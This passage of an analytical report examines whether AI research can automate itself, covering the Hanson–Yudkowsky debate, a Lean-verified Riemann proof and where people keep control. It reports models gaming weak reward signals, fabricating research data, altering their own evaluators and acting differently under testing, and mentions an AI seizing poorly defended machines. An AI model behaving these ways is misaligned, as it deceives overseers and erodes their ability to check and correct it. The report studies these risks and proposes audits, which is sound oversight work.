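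These tests differ mainly in what people had already supplied. In the training-speed task, the weak-to-strong project and TasteVal, people had chosen a worthwhile, solvable problem and written a score that showed whether each attempt had helped. An agent can then try hundreds of changes and keep the best. The NeurIPS questions came without a score, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, and they went wrong at that step. InnovationEval did have a score, but small changes to known methods weren't enough to reach the target.

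METR's estimate doesn't conflict with the failures because it describes a company whose staff use AI. A researcher who picks a good problem, hands the experiments to Claude and notices when a result looks suspicious can get much more done, even if Claude working alone would have wasted the week. Anthropic says that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental, which suits what Claude can do. This is fair for the past few years, but a company that made only small improvements might eventually run short of them.

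The estimate may also be somewhat too favorable to AI because it covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for automated experiments to improve. Users may have gained less. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical participant thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

So people now contribute mainly by choosing the problem, deciding when an approach is hopeless, and judging which results to trust. They do these things largely because AI systems are still worse at them, not because anybody has reserved them for people. If that is the reason, people will stop doing them when better models arrive. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend in Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. That forecast is weakest on the choice of problems. TasteVal, which shows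 the fastest improvement, doesn't measure this skill, and the tests that do are only a few months old, too new to show a trend.

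## Does the history of tools predict anything about AI research?

The history of tools is a fairly good guide to which steps machines will take over first in AI research, because machines have mostly taken over steps where people could state exactly what counted as success. It is a poor guide to how fast the whole loop will run. None of the older loops that produce better tools has ever run without people, so they can't show how a fully automated loop would behave.

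### A company that improves its own tools

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in blog posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable than anything else.)

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson imagined a company whose tools help improve one another. The company, UberTool, keeps its improvements secret and uses them to make its tools better still, until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they "usually run out quickly". He counted at most three in all of human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

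Hanson's next post, "Engelbart as UberTool?", offered Douglas Engelbart's team as the closest real example, since it built computer tools in order to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If better tools could let a small group get far ahead, this one should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson wrote in "Friendly Teams" that its tools hadn't made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because a tool also needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

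Ramez Naam makes a similar argument about companies, which he regards as superhuman intelligences made of people and computers. "The corporations don't seem to have gone through a fast takeoff", he says in Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* One reason he gives is that some problems get harder much faster than computers improve. If every extra item in a problem doubles the number of combinations to search, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items. This limit applies to finding exact answers, but chip designers need only a good layout, so they use simulated annealing, an approximate search method.

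Naam also calculated what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind rose with the square of its intelligence. By his calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself (√2 / 2 is about 0.7). But by that rule the human designers, at level 1, couldn't have built an AI at level 2. If we adjust the rule so that they could, each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the gains shrink. The next generations reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4.

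Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on it entirely. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking "can the economy explode?" Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

This is good evidence that a small team with better office tools won't progress faster than the rest of the world. It is weaker evidence that the whole world can't speed up, since Hanson himself counts up to three times when it did. One reader of the debate argued that Engelbart's plan had worked, but that the whole computer industry had carried it out.

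### A tool that is itself a mind

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", a reply to Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work, because the hard part of writing happens in the brain, which a mouse can't improve. In his hypothetical example, Engelbart expects word processing to make researchers 20 percent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, so the real gain is 2 percent.

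Secrecy wouldn't have helped much either. If a company produces 1 percent of the progress it relies on, a 50 percent boost to its own work speeds up that progress by only 0.5 percent. But Yudkowsky wrote that "if your UberTool was itself a mind", it might take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work, and the outcome would then be different.

Yudkowsky developed the point in "Recursive Self-Improvement", also on Overcoming Bias. He used a compiler that compiles itself as his example of a loop that gains once and then stops. EURISKO, an early AI program, could revise its own rules of thumb. According to him, its first changes helped it make a few more, and then it stalled. Both programs were far weaker designers than the people who wrote them. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve its own memories could use the improved memory while working on its next change.

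Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $300 over 30 years if its owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it at the same rate. He concluded that a process applied to itself should "either flatline or blow up", since steady progress would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

His evidence against strongly diminishing returns came from evolution. Our ancestors didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. One commenter suggested that evolution may often have enlarged the brain instead of improving its design. Another, Goetz, objected that research within a single field, such as computer chips, does get diminishing returns. The later estimate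 that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did supports Goetz. But better chips didn't make those human researchers more intelligent, so the estimate doesn't settle what would happen if researchers' intelligence rose with each generation of chips.

Hanson replied that people can describe almost anything as entirely new or as one more case of something familiar, and that the question is which similarities matter. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the feedback loop can't show that the loop is unimportant. Both are right, so settling the argument requires measurements. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Estimates of whether AI research can accelerate itself are attempts to measure roughly that.

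So far, AI research has neither stalled nor accelerated explosively. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before looks like the moderate outcome that Yudkowsky thought so unlikely. This pace doesn't refute his prediction, which will apply only once people no longer drive the improvement. He expected that an early AI would need people to do this before it could improve itself, and they are still doing it.

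### What is different about AI?

Earlier tools contributed few ideas for their own improvement. A lathe contributed none, and Souper found only the kinds of compiler improvements its designers had set it to look for. AI systems already propose useful experiments in AI research, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) suggests that, if current trends continue, they may propose creative new research directions too. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat Engelbart's experience. Still, Yudkowsky's arithmetic about the typewriter also applies to AI that writes code, because much faster coding won't make research much faster if coding was never the hard part.

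People can copy and test software much faster than metal or silicon, but that speed alone can't make a loop run away. Compilers are software too, and by Proebsting's estimate they made programs only about 4 percent faster each year. AI experiments can also be slow. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* lists expensive experiments and months-long training runs among the possible bottlenecks.

Tacit knowledge slowed the spread of earlier technologies, but it needn't slow the spread of an AI system's abilities inside the company that owns it. The laboratories that built TEA lasers had to learn from one another, whereas a company can copy a trained model, and every copy has the same skills, even if nobody can explain them.

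The older cases remain a good guide to the supply of chips and power, which AI still depends on. Better software can get more from existing chips, but factories still take months to process a wafer. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could gain computing power quickly by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet. Even if it did, the gain would come only once, and people or AI would then have to build more machines.

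The history of tools is least helpful when the product can respond to being tested. A screw's thread didn't change when Troughton examined it under a microscope. Thompson's altered compiler behaved differently when it compiled certain programs, but only because he had written it to do so. An AI system might work out that it is being tested and behave differently without anyone having intended this. More precise measurement wouldn't solve that problem, and a more capable system might make it worse.

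### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows what can happen when a difficult problem has an exact specification. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

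Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that checking such a proof means going all the way down to the foundations of mathematics. If a person could check one of Alpöge's lines every ten seconds, the job would take about 24 years of full-time work. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

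1. Experts had already confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, including independent ones written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check ran on a copy of the proof that couldn't execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker separately went through the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, but that matters little because other people can repeat them without it.

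Machines took over checking the proof, but people still decided what it should prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows why that decision still needs care. He gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so his version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. It would reject any attempted proof, but it can't detect that the statement differs from what Fermat meant.

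An expert can spot that mistake in two lines. Another recent result is the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. He also found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might assume so.

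People also helped to find the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. No outsider has separated Alpöge's ideas from Claude's, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone. But it is strong evidence against the view that AI can only make small changes to known methods, because the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the proof's new ideas.

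Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, but it still assumed thirteen things that are proved in the Lean version. Mathematicians could accept the result before they understood it because they trusted the statement and the checkers.

### How much of AI research has a specification like this?

Only a small part of AI research seems to have a specification as exact as a mathematical theorem. Much more of it has a score, which is useful but leaves more for people to judge:

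| Task | What a machine can check | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program is correct | every step of the proof | whether the theorem says what people meant |
| Speed up training code | running time and test results | whether the tests miss a fault |
| Find a better training method | scores in small experiments | whether the gain is luck, and whether it lasts in larger models |
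| Decide whether a model is safe | its behaviour in chosen tests | how it will behave elsewhere |

The Lean checks took about a day, but testing a new method on a full-sized model may take months. This difference matters a lot for any loop that tries thousands of changes and keeps the best.

A commenter named Finney raised this problem in 2008. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI writing a better memory algorithm for itself, and Finney asked what "better" would mean if the new algorithm stored memories well but retrieved them badly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh storage against retrieval. If it lacked that insight, he added, human programmers would probably dominate its development. This last case fairly describes AI research in 2026, when models still do much worse without a score to optimize.

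The Riemann proof therefore supports the pattern in compilers and chip design, where machines advanced fastest on tasks with exact tests. It isn't a bootstrapping loop, because proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't make Claude better at designing the next Claude.

### Four unfinished cases

Machine tools, compilers, chip design and chip manufacturing are only four cases. If each had a one in three chance of running away, there would still be about a 20 percent chance that none of them did, so their record can't rule out odds that most people would find alarming. The cases also aren't independent. Compilers run on chips, and chip factories need precise machine tools, so a delay in one can hold back the others.

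The historical loops in this report are famous, usually because they kept improving for decades. Loops that stalled early, as EURISKO did, get less attention, so self-improvement looks more durable than it usually is. Whether a loop counts as a success also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Engelbart's laboratory is a failure if the loop has to stay inside one team, but part of a great success if the loop includes the whole computer industry.

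The most serious weakness is that none of the four loops is complete, since people still choose the goals and approve the results in all of them. If a loop speeds up sharply only after the last slow human step disappears, it could look ordinary until then. The programmers who doubted that FORTRAN could work were wrong, even though their conclusion was reasonable given the systems they had seen.

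## Where can people keep control of automated AI research?

People can probably keep control longest over chips, computing power and large training runs, because they can withhold these without understanding everything an AI system has done. They are already losing control over code review, since AI writes more than they can read. They still choose the research goals and design most of the tests, largely because AI systems are worse at this work, so better models could take it over too.

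In the table, "necessity" means that AI systems can't yet do the step well enough, and "choice" means that people could hand it over to them but don't.

| Control point | Who holds it in late 2026 | Why | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research goals | researchers and company leaders | mostly necessity | models with better judgement |
| Designing evaluators | researchers, with help from AI | partly necessity | systems that change their own tests |
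| Reviewing changes | engineers and an automated reviewer | a mixture | more output than people can read |
| Allotting computing power | company leaders | choice | competition |
| Starting a large training run | company leaders | choice | competition |
| Releasing a model | company leaders | choice | need for revenue, use inside the company first |
| Supplying chips | chipmakers and governments | necessity and law | smuggling, new suppliers, more efficient software |

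### Choosing the goals

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Chen and colleagues divide this work into two parts, one of which is judging whether a proposed direction is sound. To test this judgment, the benchmark SoundnessBench had twelve leading models assess 1,099 research proposals that conference reviewers had already scored. The models were too optimistic to screen proposals on their own.

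The other part, for which nobody has a comparable test, is thinking of research directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering.

People could lose control over which research projects to pursue without deciding to give it up. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. If Claude suggests 100 projects and a manager picks five, the manager still chooses, but only from Claude's list.

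### When the score goes up and the work doesn't get done

Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgement. If they are right, whoever picks the signal has a great deal of control. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests that run the code, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. In the papers they surveyed, systems with more reliable signals generally improved more, though they call this a pattern and not a measured law.

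Unreliable signals let a system score well without doing the task. For example, some models that answer questions about images earn a reward when their answers agree with one another, so they can earn it while ignoring the image. In a separate test, seven leading models faced research tasks where the only honest response was to admit failure. When the necessary data was missing, all seven made some up. Removing the pressure to finish made them much more likely to admit that they had made up data, but they kept doing it.

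AI reviewers can also miss the problem. When they saw only the finished manuscripts, they rated the best AI agent's papers on par with the average human submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers who also examined the material behind the papers found these ratings too generous.

A-Evolve-Training is a good counterexample. This system ran the whole post-training process for a mid-sized language model over several weeks, without human involvement. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside measure did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a reason to doubt a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

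This shows that an AI system can sometimes detect a bad evaluator, but the system needed the outside measure, and people had set the objective. If a system can change every measure used to evaluate it, it has no independent measure to check them against. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) argues that researchers have to test whether a source of feedback is valid, especially when the loop can modify its own evaluator.

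A small amount of outside checking may help a lot. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. A single verification step in the third round led the models to add new information again. So people might keep some control with little effort by using a few tests that the system can't see or edit, though nobody has established how little checking is enough. The customer-service system in *CARE*, which is in commercial use, learns from simulated transactions, reviewed inspections and verified repairs, so it doesn't have to rely only on its own assessment of its work.

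### Approving what nobody has read

Code review is the clearest example of how people can still carry out a step but lose control of it. In ordinary software work, one engineer reads another's change before it goes into the shared code. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day on review, reading eight times as much code with the same care would take the whole working day.

Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think the two are already about equal. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change.

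In Anthropic's test on old website bugs, this reviewer caught some mistakes that the company's engineers had missed in their own code. But Claude may be worse at finding Claude's mistakes, because a writer and a reviewer built on the same model tend to share blind spots. An independent compiler is a better check on a suspect compiler for a similar reason. Shared blind spots matter for safety as well as for bugs, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among the safeguards that can block harmful actions by its models.

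Suppose a researcher asks Claude for a change and gets 2,000 lines of code with a short summary. The tests pass, the automated reviewer finds nothing, and the researcher approves the change after reading only the summary. The next change will build on those 2,000 lines, so it will be harder to follow, and the researcher will have more reason to rely on the summary again. After a year of this, every change will have a recorded human approval based only on a summary.

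Some OpenAI researchers seem to read little code themselves now. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one of them, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who posts as "roon", says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it for them.

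Those are remarks by individuals. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. This is consistent with reviewers paying less attention, though better code would also attract fewer comments. In randomised experiments they cite, developers learning a new programming library understood it less well if they used AI, and were not significantly faster on average. Experts working on code they know may lose less understanding.

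In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The definition doesn't require the person to understand the result, so the figure doesn't establish whether people keep control of the research.

Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. Someone who doesn't understand a change can still refuse it or hold it until somebody else has tested it. But they have no good reason to refuse one change and accept another, so their approval filters out very little.

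### An oral exam for researchers

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would test the people instead of the code:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal systems pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. It may include hundreds of AI agents' runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it.
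2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they tell the team.
3. The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display things, but not to answer. For each important aspect, at least one person has to know.
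5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The auditors are supposed to grade what people understood when they approved the work, so catching up afterwards doesn't help.

A company wouldn't need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

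chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Seventeen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58 percent chance if 5 percent would. Reaching 99 percent in the second case takes 90 audits. Auditors would therefore also look for warning signs, such as large changes with little human comment.

Passing the audit shows that somebody understood the work, but the work could still be wrong. The auditors also wouldn't expect anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. A team could pass by explaining its training code perfectly and still have trained a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody had noticed.

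The larger obstacle is speed, because a company that has to pass these audits can't go much faster than its staff can follow. The proposal is meant to impose that limit, but a company in a close race might refuse the audits because of it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing AI development.

### Computing power and training runs

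Company leaders decide how to divide computing power between experiments, large training runs and customers. They could leave more of these decisions to software, so they keep this control largely by choice. Commercial pressure favors giving automated researchers more computing power. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one thought that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

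The start of a large training run is a convenient point for people to pause AI research, because it requires a single expensive decision. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

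Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these measures would matter, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group:

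| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect because staff and AI agents can keep improving methods while the run waits, so it will presumably start in January with a better recipe than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effect can build up. The 60–90 day figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

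These results come from one model, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still hardly change when the technology arrives.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay like this is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would risk exposure by a whistleblower. Evaluators working inside the company could find out whether the delay is real, and Anthropic has begun to let some in.

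A company that sets its own limit also decides how to measure it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market launch, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that assessment. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research by August, according to its *Risk Report*. Outside assessors help only partly, because Anthropic could remove confidential evidence from what METR published, although METR kept the right to disclose that evidence was missing.

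### Releasing a model

The decision to release a model controls what customers can do with it but does little to control AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory months before anyone else sees it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The most common reason for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors, while release was most often explained by companies' need for revenue and investors.

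A review before a model's first use inside the company is therefore a better control point, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes one. Governments have less influence at that stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing it. The institute offers to help write technical standards but does not seek to impose them.

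### Supplying chips

Chips are the control point furthest from the laboratory. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and governments can restrict who gets them. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia's chips remotely, through overseas data centres, without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

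The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That is far longer than the few days Lifland attributes to Anthropic's delay, although the two figures measure different things.

But a chip licence can limit only how much computing power a company gets. A company with enough chips can automate as much of its research as it likes. The November rule applies to Chinese companies and does not stop American laboratories from doing this. Smuggling, Chinese-made chips and more efficient software could all weaken the rule.

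### Will competition remove the human steps?

A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once AI can run complete research cycles, people will be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The argument is that a voluntary human step takes time, so a company that drops it moves ahead and the others must follow or fall behind, even if none of them wants to lose control.

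Amodei accepts that commercial competition can push standards down, but also sees a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies became much more interested in the practices. This is plausible for a practice that is easy to adopt and attracts staff, but less convincing for one that would make a company lose its lead. Amodei himself also wants legislation.

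Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured more transparency. Bodkin and colleagues quote one who argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

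These numbers don't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had worked on the subject and others through personal contacts. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews also date from August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

More evidence may not bring the two sides together. *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The experts there disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or level off. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit several of their views. CSET concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. If so, companies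 and governments will have to decide which human steps in AI research to protect before they know whether those steps are needed.

Verified agreements are the main answer to the argument from competition. If every leading company has to keep a human step, none of them loses its place by keeping it. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could check. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front.

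Such an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also need a way to catch cheats, and Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but it took them decades.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to take part. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that beginning with regulation inside the United States may be good.

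An agreement would protect some control points better than others. Inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres from outside a company, but somebody has to go in and ask the people who approve the research whether they still understand it.
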